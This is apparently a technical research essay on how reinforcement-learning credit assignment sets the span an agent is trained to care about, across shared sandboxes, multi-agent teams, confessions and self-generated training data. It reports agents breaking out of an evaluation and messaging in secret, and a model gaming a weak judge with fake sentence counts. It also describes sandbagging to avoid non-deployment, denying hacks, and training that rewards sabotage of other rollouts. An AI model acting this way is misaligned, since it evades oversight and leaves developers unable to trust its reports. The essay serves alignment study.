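Suppose a model writes a script during one task, and the script is still there during the next. Training favours writing it only if the script affects the reward on the second task and that reward is used to reinforce the model's actions in the first. If both conditions hold, the incentivized episode for the first task runs to the end of the second.

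When the tasks share a repository but have separate rewards, the script left by the first rollout is like yesterday's gift in the prisoner's dilemma. It helps the second rollout do better, but under a policy-gradient method it doesn't, on average, change what training favours.

Skill libraries can create this kind of contact between rollouts. *SkillForge* (2026) describes SkillRL, a method that adds written advice from a skill library to the agent's context and gives each episode its own reward of 0 or 1. If developers keep adding lessons from the agent's own rollouts to such a library, a rollout can make later ones more successful without being rewarded for it.

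With clean sandboxes and a combined score, the other task's reward only adds noise. A combined score can also require every task to succeed. AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents operate simulated apps, groups its tasks into scenarios of three, and one of its measures counts a scenario only if all three succeed. Suppose a developer used this measure as the reward for three isolated tasks that each succeed 80 per cent of the time. The second and third tasks then succeed together 64 per cent of the time, so an action that raises the first task's chance of success by 10 percentage points raises the chance that all three succeed by 6.4 points. Training pushes the agent in the same direction as a separate reward for the first task would, but less strongly.

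A combined score makes any failure of isolation more important. If the agent could leave a note that raised the other two success rates to 90 per cent but lowered its own to 75 per cent, the combined score would rise from 51 to 61 per cent, so training would favour leaving the note.

### Resetting the environment

Developers prevent contact between rollouts mainly by giving each one a fresh environment. Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used library for training language models, requires each environment to have a reset method that runs at the start of a rollout (*TRL documentation*). The developer writes this method, so any state the developer forgets to reset can persist into later rollouts.

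In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to edit Excel workbooks, using 16 rollouts per task. Each rollout gets its own folder with a copy of the workbook, and the program can delete the folder after grading. If rollouts shared a workbook, one could overwrite another's edits, pass information to it or corrupt the file that determines its reward.

Production systems do this on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which one unit of about 160 machines runs roughly 3 million sandboxes a day. In each sandbox, files, installed packages and running services persist from one command to the next until the program stops it or it times out.

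Some contact between jobs is possible even here. For short jobs that don't need to keep state, the platform reuses containers and makes only a "best-effort cleanup" after each job. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and an agent's ordinary file search once crashed a kernel. DeepSeek also has agents build some of the environments in which other agents train, and it removes data left over from building so that it doesn't give away the answers.

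A reset can't undo what the agent did outside the sandbox, such as sending an e-mail or changing a shared database. *BunshinRL* (2026), which describes a system for copying and restoring agents' workspaces, notes that external services need separate handling for this reason. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a way to recover interrupted rollouts, likewise excludes remote services that the agent can write to and storage belonging to the host machine. A clean sandbox therefore rules out contact between rollouts only if the agent can't change anything outside it that other rollouts use.

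Developers may also keep some state on purpose. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an episode can consist of several subepisodes. Before the program replaces the agent's context, the agent writes a notes file of up to 8,192 bytes, which it can read later. The program trains the agent on writing these notes as it does on any other response. Each full episode has its own sandbox, so the notes persist between subepisodes but not between episodes.

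### Several tasks in one context

Earlier text can also be persistent state. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a flight, then a hotel, and then to write an itinerary, all in one context. The agent reads its earlier work as it goes, so its actions in one task can affect later tasks. Whether those actions get credit for the later results still depends on the training program.

If the tasks earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the program can credit the tokens in task $k$ in either of these ways, before it subtracts a baseline:

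$$C_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} R_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad C_k = R_k$$

If training uses the sum of the rewards, the incentivized episode for the flight search lasts until the program has graded the itinerary. An agent can therefore earn credit for noting the arrival time, because the note helps it choose a hotel. If training uses separate rewards, the episode ends when the program grades the flight, and training discourages the note if writing it lowers the flight reward at all.

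A developer might sum rewards across tasks without meaning to. REINFORCE adds up rewards to the end of the run, so it includes rewards from later tasks unless the developer stops the sum at each task boundary. Giving the whole context one total reward also credits actions in earlier tasks with the results of later ones.

When tasks are chained, actions in one task can also earn credit for the result of a later task in a separate context. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, trained an agent on pairs of similar AppWorld tasks. The agent can save functions it writes in the first task and call them in the second. The first task's actions receive that task's ordinary reward, plus a bonus of 1 if both tasks succeed and the agent used a function from the first task in the second. The program then subtracts the average reward for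 the group of rollouts. The invented group below shows how the second task's result affects the credit for the first.

| Rollout | First task | Second task | Advantage with separate rewards | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds | Succeeds using a saved function | +0.25 | +1 |
| B | Succeeds | Succeeds without one | +0.25 | 0 |
| C | Succeeds | Fails despite using one | +0.25 | 0 |
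| D | Fails | Fails | −0.75 | −1 |

If the tasks are rewarded separately, training doesn't distinguish between what the first three rollouts did in the first task. Adding the bonus reinforces whatever A did to produce a function that later proved useful, so the incentivized episode for the first task extends to the end of the second.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on new tasks, the agent trained with the bonus completed all three tasks in 60.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 55.4 per cent for an agent trained with separate rewards. On individual tasks, the success rates were 72.0 and 69.8 per cent. This is only suggestive evidence that credit across tasks helped. The agent also earned a bonus for completing the second task with a saved function, which gave it a more immediate incentive to use its library. The figures average three test runs of the same trained model, so they don't show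 how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Rewards summed over several attempts

Some developers extend credit across attempts so that an agent learns to explore. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn from experience in a new situation. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent up to three attempts at each task, stopping once it succeeded. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a reflection on what went wrong and started again from the same initial state.

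The researchers call each attempt an episode, but the return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ includes later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the ordinary return within the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the full return from a later attempt, and $N$ is the maximum number of attempts. The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ was usually 0.6. If the agent succeeds on its third attempt for a reward of 1, with no discounting within attempts, actions in the first attempt get 0.36, those in the second get 0.6 and those in the third get 1. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ were 0, actions in the two failed attempts would get nothing.

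This can make it worthwhile to accept a lower chance of success on the first attempt. Consider a simplified version with two attempts:

| Opening strategy | Success on first attempt | Success on second attempt after failing | Expected return, $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0$ | Expected return, $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 40% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Go straight for the goal | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 |

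Exploring has the higher return when $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is above about 0.43. The agent still has no reason to fail on purpose, because an immediate success is worth 1 and a success on the next attempt is worth only 0.6.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts with their method and with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested.

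| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shop | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and the shop, the agent trained across attempts did worse than the ordinarily trained agent on the first attempt but much better by the third. We would expect this if it had learned to give up some immediate success for information. But it trained on eight series of up to three attempts at each task, while the ordinary method used 24 independent attempts. It therefore had only a third as many first attempts to learn from, which could explain part of the difference. It might also do better on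 later attempts because training improved its use of reflections, even if it didn't explore more on the first.

A discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.6 worked well for Sokoban and the shop, while Minesweeper benefited from a higher value, such as 0.9. Training with this method took about twice as long because the attempts in a series have to run one after another.

Under the definition used here, the incentivized episode for the first attempt covers the whole series. An agent that sacrifices the first attempt to succeed on the third is therefore pursuing a goal within its incentivized episode, even though the goal extends beyond what the researchers call an episode.

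### Parallel rollouts that share state

If the parallel rollouts in a GRPO group share state, comparing their rewards can penalize an agent for helping the others.

Suppose eight rollouts form a group, and one agent publishes a file that costs it 0.1 in reward but gives each of the other seven 0.2. The group's total reward rises by 1.3, so its mean rises by 0.1625. The author's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, changes by

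$$-0.1 - 0.1625 = -0.2625$$

Each of the other seven agents has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.1625 = 0.0375. Training therefore makes the author's actions, including publishing the file, less likely and slightly reinforces whatever the other agents did.

For a group of $n$ rollouts, with cost $c$ to the author and benefit $b$ to each of the others, the change in the author's advantage is

$$\Delta \hat A = -c - \frac{(n-1)b - c}{n} = -\frac{n-1}{n}\,(b+c)$$

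If the rollouts were isolated, the same wasted effort would lower the author's advantage by only 0.0875, so contact between rollouts triples the penalty. Even if helping didn't reduce the author's own reward, it would lower the author's advantage by 0.175. Unlike the baselines in earlier examples, this one depends on the action, because the author raises it by helping.

Helpers fall behind any agent that doesn't help, however many helpers there are. If seven of the eight agents publish such files, the one that doesn't gains 1.4, while each helper gains 1.2 and loses 0.1, which leaves it 0.3 behind. If all eight help, each gains a net 1.3 and their advantages don't change, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others.

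The calculation assumes that the baseline is the mean of the same eight rewards and that each advantage applies only to the tokens in its own rollout. It also assumes that the agents decide independently whether to help, and that the benefit arrives before the program grades the other rollouts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but still leaves a helper with a lower advantage than an otherwise identical agent that didn't help. With a fixed baseline that the file doesn't affect, writing the file would lower its author's advantage by only 0.1.

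The result can reverse in several ways:

- **The author benefits too.** Other agents might reply with something useful, or the author might need the file later. If this is worth $s$ to the author, its advantage changes by $\frac{n-1}{n}(s-b-c)$. In the example, training favours publishing the file if $s$ is more than 0.3.
- **The readers are in other groups.** Their gains then don't raise the author's baseline, so training favours the file whenever it is worth more to the author than it costs. A file worth 0.2 to its author raises the author's advantage by 0.0875 if the readers are in other groups, but lowers it by the same amount if they are in the author's own group.
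- **The agents share a reward.** Training can then credit the author with the others' gains, as it might for a team.

Training can also reward sabotage under the same formula. If an action lowers an agent's own reward by 0.1 and the reward of each of the other seven by 0.2, the group mean falls by 0.1875 and the agent's advantage rises by 0.0875. An agent might do this by accident, for example by using up memory that the others need. Private workspaces therefore protect against training agents to harm one another, as well as against corrupted rewards.

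Shared state can also lengthen the incentivized episode in this case. Suppose one rollout publishes a file and finishes at 10:00, and a second rollout uses the file until 15:00. The second rollout's reward enters the group mean, so it affects the first rollout's advantage. The incentivized episode for publishing the file therefore lasts until the program grades the second rollout, even though training discourages such help.

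### Documented contact between rollouts

Developers can't assume that isolation will work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate were exchanging messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

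This shows that the agents made contact, but it happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't show that training had rewarded them for communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides more relevant evidence from training. It describes rare cases of unauthorized collaboration and reports that severe forms of unauthorized communication increased over one training run. It attributes the origin of the behaviour to generalization from multi-agent training.

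Communication between agents could increase during training for several reasons. An agent that finds a useful message may earn more reward, and training then credits it for looking. An agent that writes a message may get credit because the message later helps its own work, or because someone replies. Neither effect requires training to credit one agent with another's success. More capable agents may also be better at finding one another. To separate these explanations, developers would have to compare the advantages of agents that wrote messages with those of agents that only read them, and check which rollouts shared a baseline.

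## Several agents trained together

Developers also deliberately assign several agents to one task, usually to finish long tasks sooner. Each agent's actions have their own incentivized episode, so the run as a whole has no single one.

### Whose reward counts

Suppose $n$ agents work in one run, and agent $j$'s part of the work earns the reward $R_j$. The program can give agent $i$ the advantage

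$$\hat A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij} R_j - b_i$$

where $b_i$ is a baseline and $w_{ij}$ sets how much agent $j$'s reward counts towards agent $i$'s actions. The program then applies $\hat A_i$ to the tokens that agent $i$ wrote.

| Arrangement | Later events that can change the update to an agent's action |
|---|---|
| One team reward | Anything any agent does that affects the grade for the whole task |
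| A reward per subtask | Anything that affects the grade for that agent's own subtask |
| Trained coordinator, frozen sub-agents | For the coordinator, anything that affects the final grade; for the sub-agents, nothing |
| Opponents | Either side's moves, up to the end of the game or the judge's verdict |

Sharing parameters doesn't affect where the agents' episodes end. If the agents are copies of one model, an update to one agent's actions changes how all of them behave, but each agent's actions still have their own terms in the sum. Two copies therefore have separate episodes if their rewards are separate, and a team reward gives two agents the same endpoint even if they are different models.

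In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), one model plays every member of a team. At each turn, the program samples several possible messages, scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion. A message's score can't depend on what the team says next, so the episode for that message ends before the reply, even though the same model writes the reply.

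### Two agents on one codebase

Suppose two copies of a model build an online shop in the same repository. Agent A writes the payment code, and agent B writes the checkout page that uses it. The program runs A's tests at 11:00 and B's at 15:00. At 10:00, B asks A why a payment call keeps failing. A can take time away from its own work to explain, or it can ignore the message. The probabilities below are invented.

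| A's choice | A's tests pass | B's tests pass | A's advantage, reward per subtask | A's advantage, team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 70% | 90% | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Ignore | 80% | 50% | +0.05 | −0.15 |

Each set of tests earns 1 if it passes, and the team reward is the sum. The baseline assumes that A is equally likely to explain or ignore. It comes from separate copies of the project, so B's success doesn't raise it. If A and B were parallel rollouts accidentally sharing files, B's success would raise the baseline.

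If each subtask is rewarded separately, the span for A's choice ends when A finishes at 11:00, and training makes A less likely to explain. A team reward extends the span to 15:00, and training then makes A more likely to explain.

Both arrangements reinforce B's asking, at least at first, because a good explanation helps B pass its own tests. Since one model plays both parts, a reward per subtask teaches it both to ask for help and to refuse to give it. Once it always refuses, asking no longer helps.

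A reward per subtask doesn't make A's episode independent of B. If B breaks the payment code at 10:30, A's tests fail and training penalizes A's actions for it. If the program waits and runs A's tests on the finished shop, A's span also lasts until 15:00. A might gain from explaining if B then fixes a bug in the payment code before 11:00.

Developers can also mix the two. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each agent the reward

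$$r_i = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{local}}$$

In the shop example, explaining lowers A's own reward by 0.1 and raises the team's by 0.3, so training favours it only if $\alpha$ is above 1/3. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the span lasts until 15:00, but training still discourages explaining.

### Will developers reward each subtask?

Some AI safety researchers expect developers to reward each subtask of collaborative coding separately, because this gives less noisy feedback on particular actions. Helping other instances would then usually reduce a model's own reward, so training would discourage models from caring about other instances' reward. This is relevant to the later question of on-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers.

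The concern about noise is justified. In the shop example, A's own reward has a variance of about 0.19, while the team reward has a variance of about 0.38. With nine such agents whose results varied independently, the team reward's variance would be about nine times that of A's own reward, but A's explanation would make no more difference than before.

Published methods use team rewards more often than purely individual ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) tagged 84 works by type of reward, where they had one. Ten used shared rewards, 15 used hybrid rewards and four used individual rewards. Zhang chose the works to build a taxonomy and warns against treating these counts as representative of the field.

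Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a whole organisation on one reward. A "CEO" agent plans the work and hires up to eight specialists, all copies of one 120-billion-parameter model with different instructions. They share files and a message board. The reward for a run with $N$ agents is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} r_{k,t}$$

where $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at token $t$ of agent $k$, and $T_k$ is the number of tokens in that agent's record. The program turns this total into an advantage as in GRPO and applies it to every token that any of the agents wrote. It masks the messages an agent receives, just as it masks tool outputs.

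The time limit for a run rose from two hours to just over five during training, so a hiring decision in the first few minutes could get credit for work that a specialist did five hours later. The CEO can also fire specialists, but under this rule a fired specialist's actions still get credit based on the final result. The period that counts toward that credit can therefore continue after the specialist is fired.

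An idle specialist on a successful team gets the same credit as one that did the work. Over many runs this averages out, as yesterday's gift did in the prisoner's dilemma. If the specialist's work helps the team, the team gets less reward on average when the specialist idles, so training discourages idling, but the program needs more runs to detect the difference.

The model was able to learn from the team reward. Over 200 training steps, its average score on 16 benchmarks, across several sizes of organisation, rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. Rewarding each subtask separately might discourage this kind of help.

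The case for using the organisation on code is weaker. With up to eight specialists, the trained model beat its single-agent score on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, but it did worse on two of the three coding benchmarks, falling from 48.3 to 41.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's overall gain.

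DeepSeek's experiments are closer to ordinary collaborative coding. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a lead agent and its teammates edit the same copy of a repository and see each other's changes immediately. The reward combines performance on the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for taking too long. The description doesn't explain how the program divides this reward among the agents, but it mentions no separate grade for each subtask. The bonus could reward an agent for answering a teammate even if the answer didn't help with the task.

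Credit can also be divided more finely without grading subtasks separately. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) rewards the team only for the correctness of the final answer and uses a rubric to help determine how credit for it passes to sub-agents, so a sub-agent's span still extends to the final answer.

So the prediction doesn't match most of the published methods, though it may still be right about the largest developers. As Zhang points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have described coding products that run agents in parallel, but they haven't disclosed whether they train the agents to coordinate. Rewarding each subtask is also easy when each part of a project has its own tests.

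### A trained coordinator with frozen sub-agents

In its Kimi K2.5 system, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained only the coordinator, an agent that splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the sub-agents are fixed checkpoints from earlier in training, and the training process treats their outputs as observations, like the output of a tool. Moonshot chose this design to avoid unstable training and ambiguity about which agents deserve credit, since a correct final answer doesn't mean that every sub-agent did well.

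The coordinator's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final result. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the coordinator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself. That reward alone could lead it to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

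The incentivized episode for an instruction from the coordinator includes everything the sub-agents do with it, up to the final grade. The sub-agents' own actions have no incentivized episode in this training, because no update applies to them. A sub-agent's clever search may get the coordinator rewarded without making that kind of search more likely.

Moonshot limits the number of critical steps in a run, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the coordinator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the run uses 41 critical steps, although the agents take 63 steps in total. A limit on critical steps is therefore a poor guide to how much work by other agents can affect the credit for one instruction.

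### Opponents in self-play and debate

In self-play, a model plays against a copy of itself. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes SPIRAL, a method that trains language models this way on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players use the same parameters, but SPIRAL calculates advantages separately for each role.

Suppose a win earns +1 and a loss −1, and the player who moves first wins 60 per cent of games. That player averages +0.2 and the other −0.2. If the first player wins, its moves get an advantage of +0.8 and its opponent's get −0.8. If it loses, the advantages are −1.2 and +1.2. A team reward that added the two players' rewards would teach the model nothing here, because the sum is always zero.

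The episode for an opening move lasts until the game ends, and it includes the opponent's replies. The same holds for debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks a winner. If one copy makes a weak argument and the other exposes it, training on the verdict makes the weak argument less likely and the rebuttal more likely. An agreement between the copies to go easy on each other would be hard to sustain, since either could win by breaking it.

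*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes MAPoRL, in which several agents answer a question, discuss it over several turns and receive a shared reward from a verifier. Because they share the reward, an agent that exposes another's mistake helps both of them. The episode can be the same length as in a debate, even though the incentives are different.

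### An answer and a confession

An agent can also report on its own work. The organisations in *Avalon-M1* received no reward for telling people outside the team about a problem. During training they kept refusing nearly all harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they reported to humans less often. Zarov and colleagues suspect the lack of reward explains the drop in reporting, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

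OpenAI has tried rewarding honest reports directly. In the method that OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes, the model first answers the user. A system message then asks it for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. Each part gets credit only for its own reward:

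$$C_{\text{answer}} = R_{\text{answer}}, \qquad C_{\text{confession}} = R_{\text{confession}}$$

Suppose a model cheats on a programming test and its answer gets a reward of 1. The confession earns an average of 0.9 if the model admits cheating and 0.5 if it denies it. The answer's reward stays at 1 either way, so training favours admitting it. If the developers instead deducted 0.6 from the answer's reward after an admission, and credited both the answer and the confession with the total, admitting it would earn 1.3 and denying it 1.5, so training would favour denial.

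OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking with this method and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the model must have failed to confess a higher share of its violations.

In another experiment, the same weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge missed more and more of the failures. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

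Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by how much easier it is to confess than to do the task. If an honest solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing and a hack has a 50 per cent chance, the model does better by hacking. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest one does better if the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

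Their follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training generally made the model more likely to name its misbehaviour as a failure to follow a specific instruction. The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had read that a score above 50 per cent would prevent its deployment. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the threshold. Someone looking for a scheming model would most want to know about that motive. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and has tested it with relatively little computation and data.

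If an episode is the span over which training credits an output, the answer and the confession are separate episodes. The answer's episode ends once its own graders have scored it. The answer affects the confession's score, but that score can't make the answer more or less likely. Barak and colleagues expect flagrant, intentional cheating to be the easiest kind to confess convincingly, so crediting the answer with both rewards could encourage more flagrant cheating.

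The model can draw on hidden states from its answer when it writes the confession. Unless the program blocks the gradients, the confession's reward therefore also trains the computation that produced those states, just as the loss on later tokens trains earlier computation in pretraining. The model could learn to keep track of where it cut corners as it writes the answer, because this will help it confess. For this computation, the episode continues until the program has scored the confession.

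The separation can also expose a model that cares about its reward on later tasks. Such a model might deny a hack to stop developers from fixing the loophole it used. The denial would lower its confession reward, and any benefit would come in later episodes, so training would discourage the denial.

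## Training on a model's own earlier outputs

A model's outputs can also become training data, as when developers fine-tune a model on answers it wrote last week or train a new model on web pages that an older one wrote. The data then depends on what a model did, so training is no longer fully consequence-blind. janus notes that it isn't clear what a model should output when it is predicting itself.

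The later model's predictions still don't change the stored text. But the words the earlier model sampled affected what a later model would train on. The relevant incentivized episode is therefore the one in which the earlier model sampled the text.

### Four routes into the training data

Developers can have a model attempt each problem several times and then fine-tune it on its own successful attempts. STaR, a method from 2022, did this with written reasoning, keeping the reasoning that led to a correct answer. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, use a similar method called ReST-EM and show that it amounts to a policy-gradient method. Suppose the model writes $M$ samples, and sample $y_i$ for prompt $x_i$ gets $r_i = 1$ if the filter keeps it and 0 if not. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

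$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Discarded samples contribute nothing, so this is ordinary fine-tuning on the samples that remain. Whether the filter keeps a sample acts as the reward, and the incentivized episode for that sample ends when it is kept or discarded. Without a filter, every $r_i$ is 1 and the sum averages to zero, for the same reason that yesterday's gift cancelled out in the prisoner's dilemma. Training a model to imitate all of its own samples therefore doesn't shift it in any direction on average, although chance can shift it when there are few samples.

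In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs, choosing the prompts and deciding which outputs to keep. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model continue lists of numbers. They discarded every completion that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The filter checked only the format, and the training did not update the teacher.

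Text can also reach a later model without anyone planning it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. This figure covers text from many models, so any one model's share is smaller. Users decide what to publish, site owners decide what stays online, and developers decide what goes into training data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, simplify these decisions to two filters, one run by the model's owner and one by the public.

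Anthropic found an example of this while testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. The pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from a safety experiment about a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods. The transcripts lacked the instructions that set up the fiction, and the early version sometimes invented those instructions and behaved as if it had received them. Further training mostly fixed the problem, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts affected the model's behaviour more broadly.

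Text about AI in general can have wider effects. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

Models can also write the tasks for later training, or grade the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. Python ran each proposed program, rejected those that failed and supplied the correct answers. If the model solves a puzzle in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposal earns a reward of $1 - \bar r$, or nothing if $\bar r$ is 0 or 1. With eight attempts, a puzzle that the model solves with probability $p$ earns $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$ on average. This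 is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, so training favours puzzles that the model can solve but usually fails.

### Influence and incentive

An output influences a later model if the later model would have been different without it. Training creates an incentive for that influence only if the later model's results affect how much credit the output gets or which outputs are kept.

Suppose a first-generation model writes 100,000 solutions to maths problems, half of them short and half detailed. The detailed solutions contain more mistakes, but a second-generation model trained only on them would solve 60 per cent of new problems, compared with 50 per cent if it trained only on the short ones.

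The developers could keep every solution with a correct answer. They could also divide the solutions into 50 batches of detailed ones and 50 batches of short ones, train a trial model on each batch, and keep the batches whose trial model solves more than 55 per cent of a set of test problems. The test is noisy, so suppose that 40 of the detailed batches and 10 of the short ones pass.

| | Short solutions | Detailed solutions | Share detailed |
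|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the first generation | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| Kept if the answer is correct | 40,000 | 35,000 | 47% |
| Kept if the trial model does well | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80% |

The second generation learns to write the two kinds of solution in about the same proportions as in its training data. If its accuracy rises in line with the share of detailed solutions, it solves about 54.7 per cent of new problems with the correctness filter and 58 per cent with the trial-model filter.

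With the correctness filter, the 35,000 detailed solutions improve the second generation, but detailed solutions still become slightly rarer because they contain more mistakes. The improvement doesn't affect which solutions pass the filter, so the incentivized episode for a solution ends when the program checks its answer. With trial models, the developers choose which solutions to keep based on this improvement, so the episode continues until they have trained and tested the trial model, perhaps days later.

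The puzzles in *Absolute Zero* also influence later training, but the reward gives the proposer no incentive to influence it. Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward in general terms as the expected improvement from training on a puzzle, but the reward they use depends only on how often the current model solves it. If the model solves two puzzles equally often, both proposals get the same reward, even if training on only one of them would improve the model.

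Zweiger and colleagues do reward the later result. Their model, SEAL, reads a passage and writes training material about it, such as a list of the passage's implications. The program fine-tunes the model on this material, asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text, and rewards the model for material that leads to correct answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent. In a small test on eight visual puzzles, the model instead chose how to prepare the training data and which settings to use. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent before it was rewarded for good choices. A SEAL model that cares how well its updated copy answers the questions is pursuing a goal inside its incentivized episode.

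Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, give this kind of credit to individual texts. One model paraphrases Wikipedia articles, a second model trains on the paraphrases, and paraphrase $i$ earns

$$r_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\Phi$ measures a property the researchers want the second model to have, and $w_i$ is the weight of paraphrase $i$ in its training. The reward estimates how much $\Phi$ would rise if that paraphrase counted for slightly more. In one experiment, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases changed part of its output weights in the pattern of a QR code. The incentive can therefore be very precise, even when the text consists of paraphrased encyclopedia articles.

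### Where repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a mathematical tool for separating influence from incentive. The paper calls a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. There are two natural candidates for the best model:

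$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The stable model fits the data it produced better than any other model would, so retraining on that data returns the same model. The optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

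In their example of a biased coin, the model receives a feature $X$, which is +1 or −1, and predicts heads with probability $\frac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is $\frac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the prediction affects the coin. The loss is the squared error.

Each round of retraining fits the model to the coin as the previous model left it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$$

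This settles where $\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, which gives

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}$$

To find the optimum, we let the data change along with $\theta$. The expected loss is then $\frac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at

$$\theta_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

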